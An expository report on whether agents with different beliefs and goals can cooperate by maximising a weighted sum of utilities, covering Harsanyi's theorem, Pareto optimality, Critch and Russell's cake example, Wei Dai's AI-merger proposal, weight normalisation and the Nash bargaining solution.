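# When agents with different beliefs and different goals can cooperate by maximising a weighted sum of their objectives

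## The question and the terms it needs

Two parties with different goals and different beliefs sometimes have reason to let one decision-maker act for both. For example, two firms might set up a joint venture under a single manager, a couple might buy one household robot, or two countries might consider deploying a powerful AI system together. Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) opens with the last two examples and raises the practical concern that parties who cannot agree on what a shared system should do will probably get separate ones, which then compete.

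A common proposal is for the decision-maker to maximise a weighted sum. It scores every outcome by how much each party values it, multiplies each party's score by a weight that reflects their priority, adds the results, and chooses whatever gives the highest total. Harsanyi's theorem, a classic result in welfare economics, supports this for parties who hold the same beliefs. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the proposal to AI, modelling an assistant with several users as maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, within rules about who outranks whom and who may see what. It is less clear whether a weighted sum can guarantee cooperation when the parties' beliefs differ as well as their goals. The answer depends on what "guarantee" means and on what goes into the sum.

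In this report, an agent is a person, organisation or machine with its own beliefs and utility function. Some papers call it a "principal" or "player". The agents act through a joint policy, a plan for what to do after every possible observation. A robot, manager or AI system carries out the plan for all of them.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or give each of them half. Each values no cake at 0, half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares whether the cake is red or green, but they disagree about which it is. Alice thinks it is red with 90% probability and green with 10%, while Bob thinks it is red with 10% probability and green with 90%. The robot will see the colour before it divides the cake.

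### Expected utility

The numbers 0, 20 and 30 are utilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability that the option leads to each outcome:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent chooses option $A$. An expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest value. If Alice could toss a fair coin for the whole cake, her expected utility would be ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15. Getting half the cake for certain is worth 20 to her, so she would turn down the coin toss.

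The numbers therefore represent more than a ranking. If half a cake were worth 14 to Alice, she would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but she would now take the coin toss. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, however. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by any positive number, and adding any constant to all of them, would not change the agent's choices. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero at different temperatures and use degrees of different sizes.

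This freedom becomes a problem when we add two agents' utilities together. Suppose Alice restates her utilities as 0, 200 and 300. Her preferences are unchanged, but a plain sum of her numbers and Bob's now gives hers ten times as much weight as before. (Adding a constant to her utilities would do no harm, because it would change the total for every option equally.) Facts about preferences don't settle the right exchange rate either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that Alice's utilities come from her preferences and Bob's from his, and no preferences span the two of them, so we cannot assume that 10 for her equals 10 for him. A weight in a weighted sum therefore both converts units and sets priorities, and "equal weights" means nothing until somebody has fixed the scales. In the cake example, both scales run from 0 to 30 by convention, which is not evidence that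 Alice and Bob like cake equally.

### Acts, priors and likelihoods

A state is a way the world might be that affects the outcome and that the decision-maker does not control. The cake example has two states, red and green. An act is a plan that gives an outcome in each state. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) writes acts as functions from states to outcomes, so an act for the cake specifies what happens if it is red and what happens if it is green. With three possible divisions and two colours, there are nine such acts. The robot can carry out any of them because it sees the colour first. A robot without a camera could carry out only the three that ignore colour. Critch and Russell also let the decision-maker pick a plan at random at the start and then stick to it.

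An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds when the agreement is made. Its likelihood is the probability that this prior gave to what was actually observed. If the cake turns out to be red, Alice's likelihood is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. For a run of observations, the likelihood is the probability of the whole run, so the ratio between two agents' likelihoods can grow quickly. If Alice and Bob treat each cake as an independent draw with unchanged odds, three red cakes in a row give Alice a likelihood of 0.9³ = 0.729 and Bob 0.1³ = 0.001. Where the decision-maker's own actions affect what it sees, the calculation takes those actions as given. A likelihood is different from an agent's belief after the observation. Once the red cake is on the table, Alice and Bob are both certain that it is red, but their likelihoods are still 0.9 and 0.1.

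Critch and Russell assume that the agents have common knowledge of each other's priors, and they call this assumption critical. Alice knows what Bob expects, Bob knows that she knows, and so on. Both have already revised their beliefs as much as they wish to in light of their disagreement. Real negotiators are often not in this position, because learning that a well-informed counterpart expects green gives them some evidence for green.

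### Pareto optimality

One policy Pareto-dominates another if every agent expects at least as much from it and some agent expects more. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, which means that no agent can expect more without another expecting less. When agents have different beliefs, the definition must also specify that each agent calculates its expectation using its own utility function and its own prior at the time of agreement. The results for the nine acts in the cake example are as follows.

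| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 | yes |
| all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 | yes |
| all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 | yes |
| half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 | yes |
| all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 | yes |
| half each | half each | 20 | 20 | no |
| half each | all to Alice | 21 | 2 | no |
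| all to Bob | half each | 2 | 21 | no |
| all to Bob | all to Alice | 3 | 3 | no |

Cutting the cake in half whatever its colour is not Pareto optimal, because Alice and Bob both prefer the policy that gives all of it to her if it is red and all of it to him if it is green. This policy is in effect a bet on the cake's colour that each expects to win, so each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

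The clause about own priors matters here because Alice and Bob could not both prefer the bet if they shared a belief. If both gave red some probability $q$, the bet would be worth $30q$ to her and $30(1-q)$ to him. Those sum to 30, so at least one of them would expect 15 or less, which is no better than the certain half. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, raise this as an objection to the criterion. In their example, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann gives probability 2/3 to oil costing more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Bill gives it 1/3. If they stake their dollars on it, each expects to end up with about $1.33. Gilboa and his coauthors argue that trades based on different tastes are fine because tastes cannot be wrong, but that Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil. People disagree about whether a joint policy should honour such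 bets. The standard definition does, and it takes no account of how anyone feels once the colour is known.

### What "guaranteed to cooperate" can mean

A result about cooperation might establish efficiency, participation or stability. Efficiency means that the joint policy is Pareto optimal, so no other available policy could raise one agent's expected utility without lowering another's. Participation means that every agent expects at least its outside option, which is what it expects without joining. Stability means that no agent later gains by leaving.

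A policy can be efficient without being acceptable to both sides, even when they are only dividing a cake. Suppose that, without a deal, Alice and Bob would toss a fair coin for the whole cake, so that each has an outside option worth 15. The policy "all to Alice" is efficient, since every alternative leaves her worse off, but Bob would reject it because he expects 0 from it. Critch makes the same observation about two nations, noting that a policy that maximises one side's utility and ignores the other's is Pareto optimal, but no one would expect the two to agree on it. Using a weighted sum does not by itself solve this problem. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, Treutlein (2023) shows that maximising a common weighted sum reaches a Pareto optimal outcome, but warns that weights chosen by putting everyone's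 utilities on a standard scale can leave some agents worse off than without a deal.

An equal split, whatever the colour, is the opposite case. Its only flaw is that it is inefficient. Both agents expect 20, which is more than they expect from the coin toss, and neither has any reason to walk away once the colour is known.

The bet on the colour is efficient, and each agent expects 27 from it, so both would join. Suppose the cake then turns out to be red. Bob is due nothing, but he expects 15 if he can still back out and insist on the coin toss. Whether he does so depends on what holds him to the agreement, which the definition of Pareto optimality doesn't cover. Critch and Russell also make their hopes for better contracts conditional on the parties remaining willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled.

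Economists studied a related problem well before AI researchers did. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) distinguish six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which people's welfare is evaluated and in whether their incentives are taken into account. They give an example of a decision rule that is efficient when incentives are taken into account, but that the people living under it may still unanimously reject. They call a rule "durable" if it can resist such rejection, and prove that some rules are both durable and efficient.

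With three or more agents, groups can leave as well as individuals. Suppose three agents have 12 units to share, any one of them could secure 2 alone, and any two could secure 7 together. A split of 8, 2 and 2 uses all 12 units and gives each agent at least what they could get alone, but the two agents with 2 each could leave together and share 7 instead of 4. In cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group earns together, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025) presents efficiency, individual rationality (its term for participation) and coalitional rationality as successively stricter requirements on a division. *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (2026) applies the same distinctions to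 households and firms that settle their electricity accounts jointly.

### Three readings of "maximise a weighted sum"

Agent $i$ has utility function $U_i$ and weight $w_i$, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The expectation under agent $i$'s beliefs is $\mathbb{E}_i$, and $\pi$ is a joint policy. When the agents' priors differ, "maximising a weighted sum" can mean three different procedures.

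(a) One group belief and one summed utility. The group adopts a single probability distribution $P$, adds the utilities into one function, and behaves like a single agent who has that belief and that utility:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_i w_i U_i\,;\,\pi\Big]$$

$P$ has to come from outside the formula. It could be an average of the agents' probabilities, an expert's forecast, or one agent's beliefs.

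(b) Own beliefs, whole policies. Before anything is observed, each agent's prior is used to evaluate each complete policy for that agent, and the group commits to the policy with the highest weighted total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[U_i\,;\,\pi]$$

(c) Own beliefs, one decision at a time. The decision-maker waits for an observation $o$, lets each agent's beliefs update on it, and chooses the action $a$ with the highest total, using the same weights every time:

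$$\max_{a}\ \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[U_i \mid o, a]$$

It does this afresh after each new observation, on the understanding that it will make its later choices in the same way.

The three sums treat the cake example differently. Let $w$ be Alice's weight and $1-w$ Bob's, and consider the act in the second row of the table, which gives the cake to Alice if it is red and halves it if it is green. Under (a), with a group probability $q$ of red, the act scores $30wq + 20(1-q)$. Under (b), it scores $29w + 18(1-w)$, using the values in the table, and the robot compares that with the totals for the other acts. Under (c), the robot does not score the act. It looks at the cake, sees red, and compares $30w$ for giving it all to Alice, $20$ for cutting it in half, and $30(1-w)$ for giving it all to Bob. The 90% and the 10% do not enter that comparison because Alice and Bob now agree about the colour.

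If the agents share a prior and the group adopts it, the distinction hardly matters. The weighted sum of expectations is then the expectation of the weighted sum, so (a) and (b) are the same formula. A single expected-utility maximiser does equally well deciding step by step or planning everything in advance, so (c) leads to equally good policies. This may be why people seldom say which procedure they mean. Yang and colleagues' formula for their multi-user assistant has terms for each user's weight, authority, private context and utility, but none for each user's beliefs, so it is compatible with all three.

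## Why a weighted sum works when beliefs are shared

People who defend weighted sums tend to cite Harsanyi's theorem, but they sometimes mean a different result, a fact of geometry. Harsanyi's theorem says that if a group has preferences of its own, and these respect the members' preferences in a particular way, then the group's preferences amount to a weighted sum. The geometric fact concerns a single policy. If the policy is efficient, it has the highest weighted sum for some set of weights, even if nobody used weights to choose it. Critch and Russell credit Harsanyi with the geometric fact, an easy mistake because the formulas look alike. But the premises differ, and only Harsanyi's theorem requires the agents to share beliefs.

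### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group that has to choose between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. He assumed that every member ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the group does too, using a utility function of its own. He also assumed that whenever all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent between them. Economists call this last condition Pareto indifference. It follows that the group's utility function $U_G$ is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

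$$U_G = c_0 + \sum_i c_i U_i$$

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof for a finite number of outcomes. We can write a utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and a lottery as a list of probabilities. To find the lottery's expected utility, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Any two lists are perpendicular if this calculation gives zero.

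Suppose that the group's list of utilities is not a weighted sum of the members' lists plus a constant. Then we can split it into a part that is such a sum and a leftover list $v$, which is perpendicular to every member's list and to the constant list (1, 1, …, 1). Take the lottery that makes all outcomes equally likely and add $\varepsilon v$ to its probabilities, with $\varepsilon$ small enough to keep them all positive. The changes sum to zero, because $v$ is perpendicular to the constant list, so the result is still a lottery. No member's expected utility changes, because $v$ is perpendicular to each of their lists. But the group's expected utility rises by

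$$\varepsilon\,(U_G \cdot v) = \varepsilon\,(v \cdot v) > 0.$$

The group now prefers the new lottery even though every member is indifferent. This contradicts Pareto indifference, so there cannot be a leftover. Less formally, if part of the group's utility function did not come from the members, the group would care about something that none of them cares about.

The theorem rules out some objectives that sound reasonable. Suppose the robot from the cake example can also throw the cake away, which is worth 0 to both Alice and Bob. Its designer wants it to care about equality, so it adds up their utilities and deducts 5 if one of them gets everything. Giving one of them the whole cake then scores 25, halving it scores 40, and throwing it away scores 0. The robot must choose between tossing a coin for the whole cake and a lottery that halves it with 70% probability and throws it away with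 30%. Alice and Bob each expect 15 from the coin toss and 14 from the other lottery, so both prefer the coin toss. But the robot scores the coin toss at 25 and the other lottery at 0.7 × 40 = 28, so it chooses the other lottery against both their wishes.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, uses this kind of conflict to argue against giving an AI that acts for all of humanity an extra term for equality. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.) The post argues that equality matters because people dislike risk, and that their utility functions already reflect this, as when Alice values a guaranteed half at 20 and a coin toss for the whole at 15. Someone who values equality for its own sake can instead reject one of the theorem's premises. One commenter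 replied that the proper response to a person who dislikes a theorem's conclusion is to ask which premise they reject.

A weighted sum still approximates the group's utility when the premises are only slightly violated. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a group never goes against a unanimous ranking by more than $\varepsilon$ on its own utility scale, then some weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant stays within $\varepsilon/2$ of the group's utility for every lottery. For the equality-loving robot, $\varepsilon$ is 5. Alice and Bob are indifferent between the coin toss and a 75% chance of halving the cake, since both are worth 15 to each of them, but the robot scores the coin toss at 25 and the chance of halving at 30. No violation is larger than this difference of 5, and the plain sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities minus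 2.5 is always within 2.5 of the robot's score.

### Which unanimity gives which weights

Pareto indifference doesn't determine the sign of the weights. Hänni points out that a group that tries to minimise its members' total utility also satisfies it, because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. A robot with that objective would always throw the cake away. To get sensible weights, the group has to respect its members' preferences as well as their indifference. Nascimento matches each version of the Pareto principle to a restriction on the weights.

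| Pareto principle | What the group must do | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | be indifferent if every member is | any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | like $x$ at least as much as $y$ if every member does | zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | do the same, and strictly prefer $x$ if some member also strictly prefers it | all positive |

The LessWrong post instead assumes that the group must prefer $x$ to $y$ if every member strictly prefers it, and that there is at least one pair of options, $C$ and $D$, for which everyone strictly prefers $C$ to $D$. These assumptions are enough to derive Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between $A$ and $B$. If we mix a small chance of $C$ into $A$ and the same chance of $D$ into $B$, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the group must too. As that chance shrinks to zero, continuity implies that the group cannot strictly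 prefer $B$ to $A$. Swapping $A$ and $B$ in the argument shows that it cannot strictly prefer $A$ to $B$ either.

This condition gives weights that are zero or positive, so it is a rather weak protection. A robot that copies Alice's utility function, with a weight of 1 on her and 0 on Bob, respects every preference that Alice and Bob share.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer any particular weights. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, stress that it cannot justify even equal weights, because choices do not determine the scale of anyone's utilities. Choosing the weights is a question of bargaining or fairness.

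### The supporting-line argument

The geometric fact requires only the expected utilities that the available policies can deliver. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the probability of each colour. Plot Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. Giving Alice the whole cake yields the point (30, 0), halving it yields (20, 20), and giving Bob all of it yields (0, 30). If the robot picks between two policies at random at the start, it can reach any point on the straight line between their points. The achievable points therefore form a triangle with these three corners. Making the division depend on the colour adds no points, because with shared beliefs the colour is just another randomising device.

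The efficient points are those on the two edges that meet at (20, 20). Alice's and Bob's weights sum to 1, and the policy with the highest weighted total depends on Alice's weight as follows.

| Alice's weight | Highest weighted total |
|---|---|
| below 1/3 | all to Bob |
| exactly 1/3 | tie between all to Bob, half each, and any mixture of the two |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | half each |
| exactly 2/3 | tie between half each, all to Alice, and any mixture of the two |
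| above 2/3 | all to Alice |

Every efficient point appears somewhere in the table, and this holds for any convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. To prove it, take an efficient point $p$. The points that are strictly better than $p$ for both agents fill the quadrant above and to the right of it, and none of them is achievable. The quadrant and the achievable set are both convex and don't overlap, so we can draw a straight line that separates them, and it has to pass through $p$. We can write the line as

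$$w_A x + w_B y = k,$$

with the quadrant on the side where the total is higher. Neither weight can be negative. If $w_A$ were, we could move far enough to the right within the quadrant to end up on the wrong side of the line. Since no achievable point lies on the higher side, $p$ has the highest weighted total. With more than two agents, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

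The proof finds weights that fit a policy already chosen, without assuming that the group has preferences. Those weights may not fit the choice from another set of options. Suppose Alice and Bob always choose the efficient policy that gives them equal expected utilities. With the cake, they choose half each, which fits any weight for Alice between 1/3 and 2/3. On another day their efficient options lie on a straight line from (30, 0) to (0, 90), so they choose (22.5, 22.5), which fits only a weight of 3/4 for Alice. No single set of weights fits both choices. In Harsanyi's theorem, the weights are the same for every choice because the group has one utility function.

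Convexity matters too. If half a cake were worth only 14 to each person and the robot couldn't randomise, half each would still be efficient, since the other two divisions leave one person with nothing. But no weights would select it, because its weighted total would always be 14, while the better of the other two divisions would always score at least 15. Allowing a coin toss for the whole cake restores convexity. It also makes half each inefficient, because both people would expect 15 from the toss.

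### What a zero weight can miss

The argument shows that every efficient point maximises some weighted sum. The converse, that maximising a weighted sum gives an efficient point, holds if all the weights are positive, since a policy that was better for one agent and worse for none would have a higher total. It can fail if a weight is zero. Suppose the robot also has a cup of coffee, which Bob values at 5 and Alice doesn't drink. With a weight of 1 on Alice and 0 on Bob, the robot gives Alice the whole cake, and what it does with the coffee doesn't affect the total. Pouring the coffee away leads to (30, 0) and handing it to Bob leads to (30, 5). Both have a weighted sum of 30, but pouring it away is not efficient, because handing it to Bob is better for him and no worse for Alice.

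This is a problem for Lemma 1 in Critch and Russell, which states that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum for some weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. Under the standard definition of Pareto optimality, which they use, every Pareto optimal policy does maximise such a sum, but the coffee example shows that a policy can maximise one without being Pareto optimal. One repair is to weaken the definition, so that a policy fails only when another would make everyone strictly better off, but it is better to require positive weights. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, prove that positive weights reach all the efficient points, and no others, when the achievable set has flat sides and a finite number of corners. Critch and Russell's set has that shape because their agent has finitely many possible actions, observations and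 time steps, so their lemma is true if every weight must be greater than zero.

When the frontier is curved, positive weights can miss some efficient points. In an example from Che and colleagues, two people share one unit each of two goods. The first person cares only about good 1, and the second gets utility equal to the square root of their share of good 1, plus their share of good 2. Giving the first person all of good 1 and the second all of good 2 is efficient, but no pair of positive weights selects it. The second person benefits so much from a very small amount of good 1 that any positive weight on them makes the weighted sum higher if they get some. With a weight of 0.99 on the first person, that amount is about 0.003% of the good. To reach the exact point, we have to put all the weight on the first person, and then the sum is the same whether good 2 goes to the second person or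 is wasted.

Che and colleagues solve this by maximising in rounds. Each round applies new weights to the options that tied for best in the previous round, and every weight in the last round is positive. They prove that an option is efficient if and only if some such sequence leads to it, and that reaching it never needs more rounds than there are agents. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a version with a single round, whose weights are hyperreals, an extended number system that includes positive numbers smaller than every positive real number.

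### Merging two AIs into one

The cryptographer Wei Dai suggested that AIs with different goals might find it more efficient to merge than to trade. They would jointly build a successor whose utility function was a weighted sum of theirs and hand over all their resources to it. Merging is an appealing way to enforce a deal because neither of the original AIs would have the means to break it. But they would still have to agree on which efficient policy to aim for, which leaves room for hard bargaining and threats.

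Dai then found a case in which the proposal fails. One AI wants paperclips and scores 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if, for example, they fight a destructive war or each convert half of the universe. Suppose a merged AI would have a 98% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and a 97% chance of reaching the staple target. With equal weights, it would make paperclips, and the staple AI would expect a score of 0. If the staple AI knew this in advance, it would refuse to merge.

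Adjusting the weights doesn't help. The efficient points lie on a straight line from (0.98, 0) to (0, 0.97), and the merged AI picks one end unless the weights balance exactly, in which case every point on the line ties. The weighted sum then allows a fair compromise but doesn't favour it over giving everything to one side. In a comment on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Dai gave a version with a 90% target, in which each AI has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. Each would reject a merger certain to pursue the other's goal but accept one equally likely to pursue either goal.

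The two AIs could get that even chance by tossing a coin they both trust and building a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. In the 60% example, this would be worth 0.49 to the paperclip AI and 0.485 to the staple AI. More generally, they could bargain over a probability distribution for the weights and draw the actual weights from it. A rule that broke exact ties at random would also work. If the frontier has a flat part that turns into a curve, they might also need Che and colleagues' rounds to reach the point where the flat part ends.

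Dai accepted that the coin technically works but found it unsatisfying. An expected-utility maximiser can never strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its results, because the value of the toss is the average of the two. Yet the two AIs together prefer the toss to either guaranteed paperclips or guaranteed staples, if both of those would be unfair. So the pair, taken as a single agent, isn't an expected-utility maximiser. The successor also doesn't embody their compromise, in that they had to find the fair odds themselves before they built it.

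This defect seems tolerable for cooperation, because each AI needs a policy that it would accept, and the coin provides one. The objection is a more serious problem for using Harsanyi's theorem here, because the theorem assumes that the group maximises expected utility, and a group that insists on fair odds does not.

Other commenters questioned the participation condition, which requires the merged AI to leave everyone at least as well off as before. One pointed out that a kidnapper would be worse off if the victim went free. Dai replied that the condition comes from bargaining and has little to do with altruism, because anyone who would lose from an AI project has a reason to try to shut it down.

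Some welfare economists also defend randomisation. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey propose averaging people's choices instead of their utilities. In their example, 90% of one population and 30% of another prefer option $a$ to option $b$. If the two populations count equally and everyone's preference is equally strong, a planner who adds up utilities always picks $a$. If the second population's preferences are three times as strong, this planner always picks $b$, though nobody's choices have changed. A planner who averages the choices picks $a$ with 60% probability in both cases.

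### Where shared beliefs come in

Harsanyi's theorem needs shared beliefs because it is about lotteries. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato begins with a single set of lotteries that all the individuals rank. When Hänni's proof shifts the probabilities by $\varepsilon v$, every member and the group evaluate the same new list of probabilities. If Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of a cake, "all to Alice if the cake is red, all to Bob if it is green" does not correspond to one list. Alice thinks she has a 90% chance of getting the cake and Bob thinks she has a 10% chance, so the proof has no shared list to shift.

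Part of the theorem still holds if the agents disagree about some events but agree about others. Alice and Bob may disagree about the colour of the cake and still agree that a coin is fair. Nascimento describes a setting, used in earlier work on differing beliefs, in which the agents and the group agree on the probabilities of enough events. The theorem applies to gambles on those events, so the group's utility function over outcomes is still a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions. This doesn't determine what the group should believe about the colour of the cake.

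The supporting-line argument requires the agents to share beliefs only about the device they use to randomise. It assumes that the achievable set is convex, and tossing a fair coin between two policies gives each agent the average of its expectations for the two, whatever else it believes. When Alice and Bob disagree about the colour, their bet on it adds the point (27, 27), far outside the old triangle. There are still weights for which this point maximises the weighted sum. With equal weights, its total is 27, compared with 20 for half each.

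We need shared beliefs to turn that total into an objective for a single expected-utility maximiser. When the agents have a common prior, the total equals the expectation of one summed utility function, which the robot can maximise.

Shared beliefs also allow the weights to stay fixed as the robot learns. After the robot makes an observation, each agent's term in the sum is multiplied by that agent's likelihood for the observation. Critch and Russell derive their version of Harsanyi's formula by noting that agents with the same prior have the same likelihood, so the factor cancels and the original weights still pick the best action. Alice's and Bob's likelihoods for a red cake are 0.9 and 0.1, so they do not cancel.

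## Choosing weights that leave every agent better off

When agents share beliefs, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum, but an agent who can refuse will accept only some of those policies. Treutlein gives an example with two agents who agree about all the facts. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on Alice's goals or on Bob's. If $A$ is what Alice spends on her own goals and $B$ is what Bob spends on hers, their utilities are

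$$U_{\text{Alice}} = A + B, \qquad U_{\text{Bob}} = \sqrt{2(10-A)} + \sqrt{2(5-B)}.$$

Every unit is worth the same to Alice. Bob has diminishing returns: the first half unit that either person spends on him is worth 1, but raising his total to 2 takes another 1.5 units. Their outside options, which are what they get if both spend everything on their own goals, are 10 for Alice and √10 (about 3.16) for Bob.

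Both can do better, because Alice's first few units would help Bob a lot, while his own last few units help him only a little. Suppose they maximise a sum with weight $w$ on Alice's utility and 1 on Bob's. (Only the ratio matters, so the weights need not add up to 1.) Once someone is spending $x$ units on Bob, further spending benefits him at a rate of $1/\sqrt{2x}$ per unit. The same spending on Alice would add $w$ per unit to the sum. The sum is highest when these rates are equal, so Alice and Bob should each spend $1/(2w^2)$ on him. This gives

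$$U_{\text{Alice}} = 15 - \frac{1}{w^2}, \qquad U_{\text{Bob}} = \frac{2}{w},$$

provided that $w$ is at least 0.32, since below that Bob's 5 units run out.

| Weight on Alice | Alice gets | Bob gets | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.75 | 5.00 | Alice |
| 0.447 | 10.00 | 4.47 | nobody (Alice is indifferent) |
| 0.52 | 11.31 | 3.84 | nobody |
| 0.632 | 12.50 | 3.16 | nobody (Bob is indifferent) |
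| 1 | 14.00 | 2.00 | Bob |

Every row is efficient, but with equal weights Bob would lose more than a third of what he has without a deal. To be no worse off than without a deal, Alice needs $15 - 1/w^2 \ge 10$ and Bob needs $2/w \ge \sqrt{10}$, so only weights between about 0.447 and 0.632 work for both.

### Why separate agents need the same weights

If Alice and Bob have no robot or manager to act for them both, and each spends their own units, they have to use the same weights or they will waste some of the gains. Suppose both want a compromise, but Alice uses a weight of 0.45 and Bob uses 0.6. Alice spends 2.47 units on Bob and he spends 1.39 on himself, which gives him 2.22 + 1.67 = 3.89. If each had spent half of that total on him, he would have got 3.93, and Alice would have had as much as before. At the margin, a unit from Alice was worth 0.45 to Bob and a unit of his own was worth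 0.6, so she should have spent less on him and he should have spent more on himself.

Treutlein proves a general version for agents whose utilities are additively separable, meaning that each agent's utility is the sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions. If all the agents use the same positive weights, each maximises its own part of the same weighted sum, so together they maximise the whole sum and the outcome is efficient. If their weights have different ratios and the frontier of what each can contribute is smooth, the outcome is inefficient. A smooth frontier has only one slope at each point, so agents with different weights choose points with different slopes and could gain from a swap like the one above. If a frontier has a kink, slightly different weights can lead to the same point, so the outcome can still be efficient.

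In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld had already argued informally against weights that favour oneself. Suppose two agents can each either take $x$ for themselves or give the other slightly more than $x$. If both favour themselves even a little, both will sometimes take $x$, and both will end up with less than if they had given. The theorem supports this argument, but it doesn't require the common weights to be fair. If Alice and Bob both use a weight of 1, they meet the theorem's condition, but Bob is still worse off.

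Common weights may also fail to determine what each agent should do. In another of Treutlein's examples, two agents can each produce any pair of payoffs that sums to 1, and they aim for a total of 1 each. All these pairs have the same equally weighted sum. If one agent produces 2 for itself and −1 for the other, while the other produces 0.5 for each, the totals are 2.5 and −0.5. The second agent would have been better off with no deal, which is worth 0. This cannot happen if the set of achievable payoffs is strictly convex, because each agent then has only one best contribution.

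### Putting utilities on a common scale

One way to choose weights is to normalise the utility functions by rescaling each with the same formula, then add them up. This suits agents who cannot negotiate, as in Oesterheld's setting, because each can work out the weights alone. They also don't have to agree on what would happen without a deal, and they get a single utility function to apply to every decision.

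The simplest formula rescales each agent's utility so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. Alice's utility can range from 0 to 15 and Bob's from 0 to 7.63, so this range normalisation gives Alice a weight of 7.63/15, or 0.51. Both would accept that weight, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose we move 4 of Bob's units to Alice, so that she has 14 and he has 1. Her weight falls slightly to 0.45, but the weights that both would accept now run from 1 to 1.41, because Bob has so little to offer in return. With a weight of 0.45, Alice would spend 2.5 units on Bob and he would spend his only unit on himself. She would get 11.5, compared with 14 if she refused.

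Oesterheld describes the same problem for a millionaire who has to give equal weight to a beggar's preferences. He also shows that the problem can remain when agents have equal resources. Suppose one agent cares mostly about a state that is rarely achievable, while another sorts all states into good and bad. Most decisions could move the second agent's score from 0 to 1 but would barely affect the first agent's, so the normalised sum nearly always favours the second.

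Variance normalisation instead rescales the utility functions so that they have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld considers it promising, citing a result by Owen Cotton-Barratt that, under certain assumptions, it is the only method that gives everyone equal voting power. But equal voting power doesn't ensure that everyone will take part. Treutlein gives a counterexample in which two agents each get 0 by default and have utilities with the same variance. The outcome with the highest sum gives the first agent −1 and the second 3, so the first would refuse. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of its outcomes gives the first agent more than 0 and so no compromise could have attracted that agent.

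The method also fails for Alice and Bob, even though some deals would suit them both. If we treat every way of spending their units as equally likely, the standard deviation is 3.23 for Alice's utility and 1.29 for Bob's. Dividing each utility by its standard deviation gives Alice a weight of 0.4. She would get 8.75, as in the first row of the table, and would refuse the deal.

### Choosing the outcome first

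The alternative is to choose an acceptable outcome and work out the weights afterwards. The best-known method is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over their outside options $d_i$:

$$\max_{x}\ \prod_i (x_i - d_i), \qquad x_i \ge d_i.$$

For Alice and Bob, let $b = 1/w$. The product is $(5 - b^2)(2b - \sqrt{10})$, which is highest when $6b^2 - 2\sqrt{10}\,b - 10 = 0$. This gives $b \approx 1.92$ and $w \approx 0.52$, so Alice gets 11.31 and Bob gets 3.84. If Alice multiplied all her utilities by 10, every product would be ten times as large and the same outcome would still have the highest product, so they don't need an exchange rate between their utilities.

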